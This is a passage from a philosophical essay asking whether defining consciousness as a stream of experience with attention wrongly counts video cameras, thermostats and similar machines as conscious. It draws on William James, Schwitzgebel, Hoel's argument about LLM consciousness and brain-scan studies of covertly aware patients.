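# Can a stream of experience and attention define consciousness without including video cameras?

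## The question and the machines used to test it

Consciousness, in the sense that concerns most philosophers of mind, means having experiences: seeing red, tasting wine, being in pain, dreaming. Researchers have not agreed on how to define it in terms of simpler things. People who try tend to say that a conscious being has a stream of experience, attends to parts of it, interprets what comes in and responds. Each part of this definition seems right as long as one is thinking of a person.

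People sometimes define consciousness as having a stream of experience and attending to it. A typical objection is that a video camera would then qualify. Images flow into the camera for as long as it runs, and a model with autofocus brings one part of the scene into focus while the rest blurs. Since hardly anyone believes that a video camera is conscious, either the definition left something out, or the words "experience" and "attend" carried a meaning that nobody has spelled out.

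*Consciousness* (2005), by the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers, sets out to explain first-person experience by an ongoing stream of sensorimotor experience together with symbolic pointers into that stream. The blog post *contra scott alexander (?)* uses the example of a camera to question the phrase "subjective experience". The blogger, who doubts that people are conscious in any special sense, grants having sensory inputs that nobody else has, which seems to cover the "subjective" part, and adds, "but so does a camera". One might answer that other people can look at the camera's picture afterwards, but the blogger points out that a good artist can also draw what he sees, and nobody thinks that this disqualifies the artist.

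On an internet philosophy forum, one participant denied that a camera is aware, then conceded that nobody definitely knows this. Another member, Isaac, asked whether anything is definitely not aware in that case. The blog post *what it is like to be a digital camera* compares its author with a camera. The author has better resolution and more senses, but claims to do nothing different in kind, and concludes that we can do without qualia (the felt qualities of experience) in our own case too. The comparison can therefore do more than expose a careless definition. Depending on which premise a person holds fixed, it can lead them towards accepting that cameras are conscious or towards doubting human experience.

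### Which consciousness

The question is puzzling partly because the word "consciousness" has many senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* (2004) lists about a dozen, some for whole creatures and some for single mental states. In the most generic sense, a creature is conscious if it can sense its world and respond to it, which a thermostat comes close to doing.

The exchange about the camera concerns a different sense of consciousness. In 1974 the philosopher Thomas Nagel wrote that an organism is conscious if there is something it is like to be that organism. His example was the bat, which finds its way by echolocation. We cannot imagine what that is like from the inside, but we suppose that it is like something. Philosophers use the term "phenomenal consciousness" when there is something it is like to be a thing or to be in a state. From here on, "consciousness"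 without a qualifier means phenomenal consciousness.

Being awake is different from having experiences. When a doctor asks whether a patient is conscious, the doctor wants to know whether the patient is awake and alert. A dreamer is neither, but still sees things and feels dread, so there is something it is like to dream.

A third sense of consciousness concerns the use of information. The philosopher Ned Block named it access consciousness in 1995. A state is conscious in this sense if its content is available to the organism for reasoning, for guiding action and, in creatures that talk, for report. This definition leaves open whether the state feels like anything. In people, access and experience usually go together, so they are easy to confuse. "I was conscious of a noise" can mean that I knew about the noise or that I experienced it. The claim that a motion-activated camera is "aware"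 of a burglar is plausible only if it means that the camera registers the burglar and that another part of the device uses that information.

### Definition, theory and marker

A condition is necessary for something if nothing can be that thing without meeting it, and sufficient if meeting it is enough. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, uses the example of a triangle, defined as a closed, three-sided planar figure, in the blog post *defining consciousness* (2008). Having three sides is necessary for being a triangle but not sufficient, because three lines that fail to meet at one corner do not form a triangle. Each condition in the definition is necessary, and together they are sufficient.

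The video camera can test only whether a criterion is sufficient for consciousness. A criterion here is a condition that someone proposes as enough, alone or with others, for a thing to be conscious. If a camera meets the criterion and is not conscious, the criterion is not sufficient. Showing that attention is not necessary would require an example of something conscious that lacks attention.

It also matters whether the person who named the ingredients was offering a definition, a theory or a marker. A definition settles which thing a word refers to. A theory explains what that thing consists in or depends on. A marker is a sign that the thing is more likely to be present. The three are easy to tell apart in the case of gold. For millennia people picked out gold by pointing at samples, and chemists later found that it is the element with 79 protons. A yellow shine is an imperfect marker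 of gold, because pyrite has one too.

There are many theories of consciousness, but none is generally accepted. Schwitzgebel, in *Three Epistemic Problems for Any Universal Theory of Consciousness* (2025), cites a review by Anil Seth and Tim Bayne that lists 22 major candidates. He adds that we are not at all close to a theory that would cover animals, aliens and machines as well as humans.

Markers of consciousness are better developed, at least for humans. In *What is consciousness?* (2025), a Francis Crick Institute panel discussion, one speaker said that research revived in the 1990s when scientists set the philosophical problem aside and looked for brain activity that accompanies experience. The speaker called this activity the "footprints of consciousness in the brain", not consciousness itself. Markers still don't provide certainty. *Can a Machine be Conscious?* (2024) points out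 that medicine has no definitive definition of consciousness and no faultless test for it, although life-and-death decisions depend on whether someone is conscious.

"A stream of experience and attention" could be a marker, a theory or a definition of consciousness. The camera is not much of a problem for a marker, because a useful marker can have false positives. A theorist can reply that the camera is very slightly conscious. But a definition, or any claim that the ingredients suffice for consciousness, faces the trivial realisation argument. This argument holds that the ingredients are not enough, because a simple thing that hardly anyone takes to be conscious has all of them.

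### Five test cases

An argument that tests a definition of consciousness against simple machines depends on what those machines actually do. Saying that a camera "sees" or that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees assumes an answer to the question being tested.

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals. As the room warms, one metal expands more than the other, which bends the strip. At the set temperature, the bending strip opens an electrical contact and turns the heating off. When the room cools, the strip moves back and closes the contact.

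In a video camera, a lens focuses an image onto a chip with millions of light-sensitive cells. Each cell turns the light that reaches it into an electric charge. The electronics convert the charges to numbers, commonly 25 to 60 times a second, then compress and store them.

An autofocus camera adds a feedback loop. In one common design, a processor measures how sharp the image is in a chosen patch, a motor shifts the lens, and the cycle repeats until the sharpness peaks. Many recent models also run software that finds a face or an eye and moves the patch to follow it.

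An image classifier is a program, nowadays usually a neural network. It takes the numbers that make up one picture and puts them through many layers of arithmetic, using coefficients fixed by earlier training on labelled pictures. It then produces a score for each label on a list, such as 0.93 for "dog" and 0.02 for "wolf". In the standard design, it keeps nothing from one picture when it processes the next.

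Unlike the other examples, fire has no sensor and handles no data. Heat drives flammable vapour out of wood, the vapour reacts with oxygen, and the reaction gives off heat that drives out more vapour. A fire flares in a draught, spreads along its fuel and goes out without air.

Fire is a useful check on the word "respond". Schwitzgebel (2026) uses a flywheel in much the same way when discussing intelligence in *AI and Consciousness*. On a liberal reading, even a flywheel responds to its environment, because it stores and delivers energy as needed to smooth out changes in speed.

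The table gives each ingredient a generous reading, the one that a person pressing the objection would choose.

| | Continuous stream of input | Selects some input over the rest | Interprets input | Responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes, a single quantity | No | Barely: warm enough or not | Yes, switches the heating |
| Video camera | Yes | No, beyond where it points | No | Only by recording |
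| Autofocus camera | Yes | Yes, the focus patch | With face detection, a little | Yes, moves the lens |
| Image classifier | No, one picture at a time | In some designs | Yes, by label | Only by giving scores |
| Fire | Air and fuel, but no data | No | No | Yes, to wind and fuel |

The autofocus camera with face detection has an entry in every column. Requiring all the ingredients at once therefore won't exclude machines unless at least one ingredient is defined more strictly, and a proposal that relies on a stricter definition has to state it.

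### Critch's interviews

Perhaps people already know what they mean by "consciousness" and we need only ask them carefully. The AI researcher Andrew Critch tried this between 2008 and 2018, as he describes in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*. He talked informally with dozens of people, mostly academics in cognitive science, AI and mathematics, usually for one to three hours each. He first asked whether they were conscious, and left out the three or so who said no or did not know. He asked the others how they could tell, then asked them to attend to whatever they could "just tell" was there and describe it.

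When someone answered with a near-synonym such as "awareness" or "experience", Critch pushed back, often two to five times. He wanted them to describe the structure of what they meant, its moving parts or subprocesses, in enough detail that one could in principle write a program to check another mind or object for it. Testing a definition against a video camera requires nearly the same detail.

Critch took few notes and reports roughly thirty conversations from memory. He heard 17 kinds of answer. Introspection, the mind's ability to look at its own parts, came up about three times, as did a sense of purpose. Eleven answers came up about twice each, including pleasure and pain, the coherence of experience, awareness of awareness, being awake, the sense of where one's limbs are, and the feeling that symbols have meaning. Four more, including the sense of balance, had one or two adherents each.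 When Critch told people what others had said, more than 80 per cent seemed surprised.

Critch concludes that people use the word "consciousness" for whatever inner experience they value for its own sake. They can then agree that consciousness matters while meaning different things by it, which he calls a "conflationary alliance". All but one of his interviewees said they valued what they had described. Many also volunteered that objects, or at least some beings, probably lack it.

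Readers objected to the method in the comments on Critch's follow-up post, *LLM chatbots have ~half of the kinds of "consciousness" that humans believe in*. One critic called the results almost "entirely noise", arguing that people have no detailed model of how consciousness works and that Critch made them talk as if they had one while not letting them use the language that best expresses their intuitions. Another commenter thought that about half of all people mean mostly the same thing by "consciousness", and that the answers Critch collected are fully compatible with this, given his method.

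The objection seems right to me as far as the meaning of the word goes.

People asked in 1600 what lightning consists of would have given many different answers, but they would all have meant the flash in the sky. Similarly, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, the many concepts of consciousness may pick out different aspects of a single phenomenon. Critch also kept talking to people with several views until they became fairly committed to one, so anyone who thought consciousness has many aspects had to choose one.

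The interviews were loose, but they do suggest that educated people have very different hunches about the machinery, so no one interviewee's list of ingredients has special authority. Some of the answers also face the problem of simple machines again, since a phone registers which way is up and a factory robot registers the position of its joints. The interviewees would presumably reply that the phone does not *feel* which way is up, but "feel" is the kind of word Critch had asked them to avoid.

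### Definition by example

Allowing those words again does not yet give us a definition. *Why it's so hard to talk about Consciousness* contains an invented dialogue in which one speaker calls qualia a primitive that nobody can define, "but you know what I mean". The other replies that he does not, and asks how he could without a definition.

Schwitzgebel proposes a solution in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*. He first rules out three ordinary kinds of definition. One cannot define consciousness by its component concepts, because it does not seem to have any, and a proposed breakdown would beg the question against those who reject that breakdown. A definition by causal role, such as defining a heart as the organ that pumps blood, fails because researchers dispute what, if anything, consciousness causes. Synonyms such as "stream of experience"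 don't help because they are just as hard to define.

He therefore teaches the concept as one might teach "furniture", by giving tables, chairs and lamps as positive examples and doors, sinks and vacuum cleaners as negative ones. His positive examples of consciousness include the coloured figures you see when you press your palms against your closed eyes, an imagined tune, the fear after a near-accident on the road, a craving for dessert, and dreams. His negative examples include the growth of your fingernails, the absorption of fats in your gut, your readiness, before anyone asks, to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four", and a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another image masks it, which can influence what you do later although you have no visual experience of it. Consciousness is then the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

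This definition works only if one obvious feature fits the examples. Schwitzgebel admits that a clever reader could invent others, such as being conscious and within 30 miles of the Earth's surface, and he asks readers not to. He also accepts that the definition would fail if the positive examples had nothing important in common. Assuming that they do is a much smaller commitment than claiming that consciousness is non-physical or that we cannot be wrong about it, and he builds neither claim into the definition.

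Schwitzgebel deliberately leaves disputed cases open in his definition. Some researchers think that you constantly experience the feeling of your feet in your shoes, and others think that you do so only when you attend to them. He puts the feet on neither list. On his account, adding attention to the definition narrows the concept to consciousness-along-with-attention and settles by stipulation a question that people still need to investigate. He treats snails the same way. A snail would be conscious by definition if "conscious" meant sensitive to stimuli, but not if it meant able to report on one's own states through sophisticated introspection. He intends neither meaning, so that whether snails are conscious remains an open question.

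The definition also leaves open whether a video camera is conscious. No machine appears on either list of examples. The closest match is among the negative examples in *AI and Consciousness*, where Schwitzgebel includes the low-level visual processes that extract an object's shape from the light striking the retina. A plain video camera does less than that. But those processes are on the list because the person in whom they occur does not experience them. This does not show that a device with only such processes has no experience of its own, though that may be likely on other grounds. Ruling the camera out would require some further fact about cameras.

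## Having a stream of experience

The American psychologist William James, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), made the "stream of thought" his starting point for the study of the mind. Other textbooks began with simple sensations and built everything else out of them. James objected that nobody has ever had a simple sensation by itself. He held that psychologists may assume at the outset only that thinking goes on, and he used "thinking" for every form of consciousness. He then described five features of thinking.

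James says that every thought we know of belongs to somebody. In a lecture room, each of your thoughts belongs with your other thoughts and not with mine. He adds that we cannot find out whether the room also contains a thought that belongs to nobody.

James holds that thought is always changing, meaning that no total state of mind ever comes back exactly as it was. This is a stronger claim than that our attention wanders. When you hear the same piano note twice, your experience of it is different the second time, because everything that happened in between has changed your brain.

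Thought is also continuous, "without breach, crack, or division", as far as the thinker can tell. When Peter and Paul wake up in the same bed, each picks up his own last thoughts and never the other's. Sudden events don't break the stream either. We hear a thunderclap as interrupting the silence before it, so the silence is still part of how the thunder sounds.

Thought deals with objects outside itself and need not also deal with itself. Many philosophers held that knowing a thing requires distinguishing it from oneself. James called this a "perfectly wanton assumption" and wrote that one might as well claim that nobody can dream without dreaming that they dream.

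Finally, thought is selective. Four men tour Europe, and one remembers the costumes and paintings, another the prices and drainage, and a third the restaurants and theatres. The fourth was so busy brooding that he remembers little more than some place names.

### Felt experience or incoming data

James was describing something he assumed existed, and he did not offer the five features as a test of which things are conscious. The difficulty comes when someone turns his description into a definition and says that a thing is conscious if it has a stream of experience.

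If "experience" means felt experience, the definition is circular. To find out whether a video camera meets it, we would first have to know whether there is something it is like to be the camera, which is what we wanted to learn from the definition. If "experience" means incoming data, we can apply the definition, but the camera meets it because it has a sensor stream, a continuous flow of data from its sensors, described without assuming that anything is felt. Kuipers builds his account on this second kind of stream and adds further conditions.

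A circular statement can still be true, and it may help a listener see what the speaker has in mind, as Schwitzgebel's examples do. But it does not help us exclude video cameras from the definition.

James's own features don't help much to exclude cameras either, if we read them as features of data. A camera's data are always changing, because random noise in the chip makes two frames of the same blank wall almost certain to differ. James remarked that even a telephone plate can vibrate for years without repeating its inner condition. The chip is also selective in the sense in which James called our senses "organs of selection", because it responds only to a certain range of wavelengths. A camera's frames are separate, but an old-fashioned microphone gives a continuous signal. Each camera's data also stay in that camera until someone copies them.

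According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each moment of experience grows out of the moments before it, even when outside events largely drive the sequence, as when someone runs to catch a ball. In a plain video camera, by contrast, the next frame depends only on the scene, apart from noise. Perhaps a flow of data is a stream of experience only if its past affects its present.

### Keeping hold of the recent past

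When you hear the last note of a bar of music, the earlier notes are still part of your experience in some way, or you would hear no tune. James called the short stretch of time we experience as the present the "specious present", a name he took from E. R. Clay. Andersen, in *The Development of the 'Specious Present' and James' Views on Temporal Experience*, explains that the present is a point on a timeline, but we experience it as having some short duration.

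James illustrates this with letters. If the present thought takes in A to G, the next takes in B to H, and the one after that C to I. He estimated that the clearest part of this window covers about a dozen seconds or less. He based this on experiments by Wilhelm Wundt and his pupil Dietze, who tested how long a series of sounds people could take in as a whole and recognise when it was repeated. Dietze's listeners managed up to 40 strokes if they grouped them in fives or eights, which makes 12 seconds at 0.3 seconds a stroke.

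Requiring the system to retain its recent past would not exclude a camera with a frame buffer. Some security cameras constantly store the last few seconds so that a recording triggered by movement can include the moments before it. At 30 frames a second, a 12-second buffer contains 360 frames, and each new frame overwrites the oldest, so the contents shift along as James's letters do.

A defender of the requirement can reply that the frames are only stored side by side in memory. James wrote that "a succession of feelings, in and of itself, is not a feeling of succession". To hear B as coming after A, you need a single state that takes in A, B and their order.

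But ordinary video compression goes some way towards this. The software compares each small block of a new frame with the frame before and may record that the block has moved three pixels to the left. That entry depends on both frames and on which came first. Someone could object that the software registers the succession without *feeling* it. This is probably true, but a definition that requires feeling is circular again.

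James also guessed at how the brain produces the specious present. The activity that each stimulus causes dies away gradually, so the echoes of the last few seconds overlap with the activity of the moment, and the amount of overlap determines how long a stretch we feel. Many cameras do something similar to reduce noise in poor light. They mix each new frame with a running average of the earlier ones:

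*y*ₜ = *a* *x*ₜ + (1 − *a*) *y*ₜ₋₁

Here *x*ₜ is the new frame, *y*ₜ is the camera's output picture, and *a* is a number between 0 and 1. A frame that is *k* steps old has weight *a*(1 − *a*)ᵏ. If *a* is 0.2, a frame from ten steps back has about a tenth of the weight of the newest one, so old frames fade gradually. James did not claim to know why this kind of overlap should produce any feeling of duration in a brain. The camera at least suggests that overlap alone is not enough to produce one.

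Philosophers disagree about what the specious present consists in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Temporal Consciousness* uses the example of a shooting star visible for about a second. On the extensional approach, the experience lasts as long as the star's flight and has earlier and later parts. On the retentional approach, a momentary state represents the whole flight. The choice makes little difference to whether the camera is included, because a one-second exposure lasts as long as the flight, and a frame buffer holds the whole flight at one moment.

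### Leaving a lasting trace

Perhaps a stream of experience has to make lasting changes to the system that has it. A camera's frame buffer holds no trace of a dog twelve seconds after the dog has walked past. Experience does change people, and James wrote that it "is remoulding us every moment".

In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel (2026) argues for a requirement of this sort by asking which theories of consciousness can be tested. To test a theory, a researcher compares what it predicts about a system's experience, given the system's internal workings, with what the researcher infers from the system's reports and behaviour.

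Suppose we replace the system with another that behaves identically but works differently inside. The extreme case is a lookup table, which lists an output for every possible input. If the theory predicts experience in the original but not in the table, its prediction has changed while the behavioural evidence has stayed the same, and Hoel counts this mismatch against the theory. If the theory makes the same prediction for both, it depends on behaviour alone, so no behaviour could contradict it. Hoel calls such a theory trivial. He set out this dilemma in earlier work with Johannes Kleiner and now applies it to large language models. Once training ends and a model's internal numbers are fixed, known methods could in principle turn it into a simpler network and then into a lookup table. He concludes that no testable and informative theory could count such a model as conscious.

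A system that learns is harder to replace. Hoel calls a system static if the same input at different times cannot produce different outputs, leaving aside randomness and changes that the inputs did not cause. A lookup table is static, but a person who learns your name today will answer differently tomorrow, so a test that includes learning can distinguish the two. Hoel adds that the learning must continue whenever the person is conscious according to the theory, because a static substitute could replace the person during any pause. He suggests that an experience may have to leave a trace to be an experience.

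A self-adjusting thermostat is also not static. If it turns the heating on at half past six to bring a room to 20 degrees by seven, and the room warms up ten minutes late, it lengthens its stored warm-up time. The next day, the same temperature at the same hour produces a different output. An engineer could make it update its estimate with every reading, so that it changes without pauses. Even a paper clip meets the condition as worded, though nobody would call this learning. Each bend hardens the metal a little, until a bend that the clip survived before snaps it.

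These examples refute any definition of consciousness as a stream of data that leaves a trace. They are consistent with Hoel's claim that continual learning is necessary for consciousness, since he doesn't say it is sufficient.

Hoel's case for necessity also has weak points. He assumes that a testable, informative theory of consciousness exists. If none does, his argument shows only that we could never establish scientifically that a static system is conscious, not that it isn't.

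Latent learning, in which a system changes without yet behaving differently, also raises a puzzle. Hoel uses it to show that theories based on learning are not trivial. But until the learner's behavior changes, a static copy would behave just like it, while such a theory predicts experience only in the learner. This looks like the mismatch he held against other theories. He can answer that a later test would distinguish the copy from the learner, and that he does not reject a theory for every isolated mismatch.

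It is also unclear how long the trace has to last. One of Hoel's examples is keeping track of what someone has just said in a conversation. If a trace that brief is enough, the camera that averages its frames qualifies, because the picture it produces from a new frame depends on the frames before it. If the trace must last for hours, the definition would exclude some experiences of people with severe amnesia, who feel the pain of a pinprick but may forget it within minutes.

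### Being able to respond differently

A hypothetical device could replay, in order, every state your brain went through in the last minute. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) discusses a related example from the philosopher Colin Klein, a videotape of a person's life. Even if the tape goes through the same sequence of states as the person did, it seems to compute nothing, let alone have a mind.

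One explanation is that the tape could not have gone on in any other way. Computation depends on what would have happened with other inputs. A calculator that shows 9 after "3 × 3" is multiplying only if it would have shown 20 after "4 × 5". A card with "9" printed on it is not multiplying. Without a condition of this kind, computation would be everywhere. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that one can pair the successive states of almost anything, such as a rock, with the successive states of any program one likes. (He also argued that, with enough freedom in how one carves up the rock's states, one can match the unused alternatives too, and philosophers still dispute this.)

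So perhaps a stream of experience requires that the system would have responded differently to different input. This rules out the replay but not the live camera, which would have recorded different numbers if a cat had walked past instead of a dog. Nor does it rule out the thermostat, which would have left the heating off if the room had been warmer.

The replay also makes it doubtful that the ability to respond differently is necessary. For one minute, the device goes through the same states as your brain, at the level of detail it copies. The two differ only in what they *would* have done in other circumstances, and it is unclear why that should affect how the minute feels. Klein points out that anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have occurred, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent anyway. But if unused abilities matter, disabling those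 silent neurons might dim a person's experience without changing any of the brain's actual activity.

The same difficulty arises if we add abilities. We could connect the replay to a standby machine that would take over if the input were different. The input is never different, so the machine never does anything, and it would be strange if connecting it turned a recording into a mind. The philosopher Tim Maudlin built a well-known argument on idle machinery of this kind.

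Those who think unused abilities matter have some replies. Campero and colleagues note that a silent neuron can still carry information, as a zero in a list of numbers does. Theories that measure integrated information also count inactive parts. But Campero and colleagues also cite Fekete and Edelman, who hold that anyone who makes experience depend on mere potential should explain how it does so. It is hard to be confident here, because believing that a tape suffers again each time someone plays it seems about as bad as believing that idle parts make the difference.

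Combining all the conditions still doesn't exclude video cameras. A doorbell camera can retain its recent past by storing the last ten seconds, and its inputs change it lastingly if it gradually adjusts its motion threshold to the traffic in the street. It also could have responded differently, since it would have recorded something else if something else had passed.

### Stepping on a tack

Each of these repairs adds one ingredient to the flow of data. Brian Tomasik, in an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, argues that no single ingredient or moment turns unconscious processing into conscious processing. He illustrates this with a sequence of 24 steps.

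Someone drops a tack while hanging up a map, then steps on it three days later. The tack damages the skin at step 5. Nerve cells carry a signal to the brain, where sensory networks turn it into an assessment of damage at step 13. The assessment spreads through much of the brain at step 14. At step 15 it combines with the brain's representations of the person and the foot, and the person realises that the foot hurts. The words "Ouch, my foot!" come at step 17. Meanwhile, the brain is storing the event in memory, learning from it, releasing stress hormones and planning how to remove the tack. At step 24 the person resolves never to use tacks again.

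Theories of consciousness differ on when the pain became conscious. According to global workspace theory, information is conscious when it is broadcast to many specialised processes at once, which points to step 14. In higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious when the system represents itself as being in that state, which points to step 15. Someone who considers speech essential would choose step 17.

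Tomasik thinks that any exact choice of step is arbitrary. Signals lead to more signals, and at no step do the neurons start doing something magical. He asks why a broadcast to the whole brain would be conscious but not one that reaches only part of it. He credits much of this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that there is no place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner audience. For Tomasik, "pain" refers to a large cluster of processes, centred around steps 14 and 15, much as a painting consists of many brush strokes. A short program that prints "Ouch, make it stop!" whenever a variable called pain_level is too high has perhaps one brush stroke. Tomasik gives it an extremely small degree of pain, too little to matter morally.

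On this view, the original definition relied too heavily on a stream of input. A camera has a counterpart to the signals travelling up from the foot, but very little that corresponds to steps 13 to 24. The doorbell camera has rudimentary versions of a few more steps, since it detects motion, saves a clip and sends an alert.

The tack example makes it plausible that an experience takes time and involves many parts of the brain. It gives weaker support to the claim that no single feature makes the difference. Dawn has no exact first moment either, but it has a single main cause. Local anaesthetics also suggest that some steps matter far more than others. If the drug blocks the signal between the foot and the brain, nerve endings in the foot can keep firing while the patient feels nothing. Tomasik wonders whether this firing might still matter slightly, mainly because he finds no clear point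 at which things start to matter. He thinks choosing a boundary is partly a matter of words and partly a moral decision. Someone who believes there is a fact about when a person starts to feel the pain will say instead that we don't yet know which step that is.

### Does experience have to flow?

Even if a stream is not sufficient for consciousness, it could still be necessary, unless there can be experience without one.

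James claimed only that consciousness *feels* continuous. He pointed out that under nitrous oxide, or in a faint, a person's consciousness can stop and start again without them noticing a gap, just as we see no hole where the eye has its blind spot. Similarly, twenty-four still pictures a second look like smooth movement in a film. So the feeling of continuity is poor evidence that whatever produces it is continuous.

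Some psychologists of James's time thought that experience comes in separate pieces. Alexander Bain described the stream as "a series of distinct ideas" and thought one could measure its speed by counting them. A few experiments seemed to support this view. Sigmund Exner found that two sparks side by side no longer appeared one after the other when they were less than 0.044 seconds apart. When Wundt presented a sight and a sound at nearly the same time, his subjects perceived them either as simultaneous or as separated by a gap, never as passing smoothly from one to the other.

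James replied that we notice a sensation in separate acts, but that the sensation itself is continuous. When we listen to a steady tone, we take it in as "the same! the same! the same!", although the tone never pauses. The experiments are compatible with his reply because they show a limit to how finely people can tell events apart, and a continuous process can have such a limit too.

James himself described an imaginary mind without a stream, in which each state disappears completely when the next arrives. Such a being might still make sensible speeches if the mechanism behind its thoughts produced them in a sensible order, but it would be aware only of the word it was saying. James doubted that it could manage a highly developed practical life, though he called it conceivable. If he was right, the concept of consciousness does not include a stream.

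Fainting may provide a more realistic case. James quotes a Professor Herzen, who reported that someone coming round from a faint has, at a certain moment, a vague and limitless feeling of existing, with no distinction between self and world. If a person had only that one feeling and then lost consciousness for good, it seems they would have been conscious, though they would hardly have had a stream of experience. Herzen's evidence is weak, because such reports come from people who recovered and remembered. But it is hard to see why the feeling would have needed later feelings to occur.

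A computer can separate the moments further. Derek Shiller, one of Campero's co-authors, asks what would happen if we paused a computation for a thousand years in the middle of an experience. Would the experience last the whole time, or would the subject feel nothing during the pause? If the subject would feel nothing, an experience can survive very long gaps in the process behind it. Could a single step of the computation then be an experience, if the computation were paused for centuries before and after it? If not, experience needs some minimum stretch of processing. That minimum is much less than a stream, and a camera does a good deal of processing every time it records a frame.

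## Responding to stimuli

If a ball flies at a plain video camera, the camera keeps filming until the ball hits the lens, whereas a person would duck. Perhaps the definition should also require a conscious being to respond to what it takes in.

Responses are our main evidence that other people are conscious. But thermostats respond too, and so do fires, in some sense.

### Responses at the bedside

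A doctor may test whether a patient with a severe brain injury is conscious by asking the patient to squeeze a hand or look up. Patients in a vegetative state sleep and wake, and sometimes move by reflex, but show no awareness of themselves or their surroundings. Patients in a minimally conscious state may reach for an object or move a finger on request, though inconsistently. *Empowering the voiceless* explains that such a response still counts as a sign of awareness if the patient can repeat or sustain it and it is too complex to be a reflex.

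Doctors therefore accept only some responses as evidence of consciousness. They have reason to trust these because people who can follow a new instruction can usually tell us afterwards what they experienced. Nobody can check a thermostat in this way, so we can learn little about machines from the marker's success in hospitals.

A patient may also be conscious but unable to move. In 2006 the neuroscientist Adrian Owen and his colleagues reported on a woman diagnosed as vegetative. They put her in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen that follow brain activity, and asked her to imagine playing tennis or walking around her house, for 30 seconds at a time. The tennis task activated an area involved in imagining coordinated movements, and the house task activated areas involved in finding one's way. Her brain activity was statistically indistinguishable from that of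 12 healthy volunteers doing the same tasks.

Critics suggested that the words "tennis" and "house" might have triggered this activity automatically. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) answered in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic reactions to words last a few seconds and occur in areas that process words. The patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds, until she heard the cue to rest, and occurred in the areas that the imagined tasks require. They also scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" without being told to imagine anything, and found no sustained activity.

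There was just one volunteer, and the control shows only that the words were not enough by themselves. It doesn't rule out that a brain could follow the instruction unconsciously. But awareness seems the better explanation, because the brain would have to understand the instruction, keep it in mind for half a minute and stop on cue, and we know of no case in which a healthy person does all this without being aware of it.

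Later studies found more such patients. *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness* describes a follow-up in which four of 23 vegetative patients produced reliable brain activity in response to commands. The largest study, *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness* (Bodien, Allanson and colleagues, 2024), covers 353 adults tested at six centres between 2006 and 2023. Examiners assessed each patient's behaviour on a standard scale. Within seven days before or after that assessment, the patient also received commands such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" during functional MRI, EEG (which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp), or both.

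Of the 241 patients who did not visibly follow commands, 60 (25 per cent) followed them in the scanner or on EEG. But 101 of the 241 already showed other signs of consciousness, such as following something with their eyes. Among the 140 whose behaviour suggested that they were unconscious, 28 (20 per cent) followed commands this way.

The tests also missed many people. Only 43 of the 112 patients who followed commands at the bedside tested positive, so a negative result is weak evidence that someone is unconscious. The centres used different methods and recruited different kinds of patients, and their rates of covert responses ranged from 2 to 45 per cent. False positives are also a concern, although Bodien and colleagues chose strict analyses to keep them rare. According to *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following on Electroencephalograms*, one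 widely cited EEG result depended on treating trials within the same block as independent. The exact share of patients who are covertly aware is therefore uncertain, but the evidence that some are is much stronger.

These patients show that consciousness does not require outward behaviour, but not that it can exist without any response, since each of them responded with a change in brain activity. Equipment can turn that change into behaviour. In October 2026, Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *A Brain-Computer Interface May Give Unresponsive ICU Patients a Voice* reported that unresponsive patients in intensive care had controlled a computer tone through standard EEG. Dreams are a better example of experience without a response to the outside world. Someone dreaming of running from a bear may lie still and not respond to anything happening in the bedroom.

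### A fire and a thermostat

Whether responding is sufficient for consciousness depends on what "responding" means. In the weakest sense, a thing responds if a cause changes it. A fire leans in the wind, a thermostat's metal strip bends in the heat, and a stone warms in the sun. Everything we can observe responds in this sense.

A stricter sense requires discrimination, which means that different inputs systematically lead to different results. The thermostat discriminates between a room that is too cold and one that is warm enough, though crudely, since it responds the same way at 25 degrees as at 30. Some nonliving things also discriminate. Limestone fizzes in vinegar but not in water, and a fire burns paper but not the brick next to it. These examples count against the claim in IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?* that every living thing responds selectively to its immediate environment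 and rocks do not. One could also require that a small signal release energy stored elsewhere, as when a slight bend in the thermostat's strip switches on a powerful heater, but a mousetrap and a spark in a dry forest meet that requirement too.

A thermostat does something more interesting than discriminate, because its output changes its own later input. Suppose that a heater can warm a room by 6 degrees an hour if no heat escapes, and that heat escapes at a rate of 0.2 degrees an hour for every degree of difference between inside and outside. Then

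d*T*/d*t* = 6*u* − 0.2(*T* − *T*ₒ)

where *T* is the temperature of the room, *T*ₒ is the temperature outside, and *u* is 1 when the heating is on and 0 when it is off. If it is 20 degrees inside and 5 outside, the room loses 3 degrees an hour with the heating off and gains 3 with it on. A thermostat that switches on at 19.5 degrees and off at 20.5 will run the heating for about 20 minutes out of every 40. On a night of −5 degrees, the heating needs about an hour to raise the room by that one degree, and the room loses it again in about 12 minutes. The room stays near 20 degrees in both cases. Engineers call this a control loop, and the temperature on the dial is its set point.

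A room's return to a steady temperature is not enough to show that the thermostat has a goal and that fires and stones lack one. Suppose the thermostat breaks and the heating stays on permanently. The equation then gives a steady temperature of *T*ₒ + 30, or 35 degrees when it is 5 degrees outside. If someone opens a window for a while and shuts it again, the room returns to 35 degrees, although nothing is controlling it. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl in much the same way. *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (Mossio, Saborido and Moreno, 2009) cites this kind of difficulty against theories that define goals by the correction of deviations. Such theories cannot separate systems that have goals from physical systems that merely settle into a steady state.

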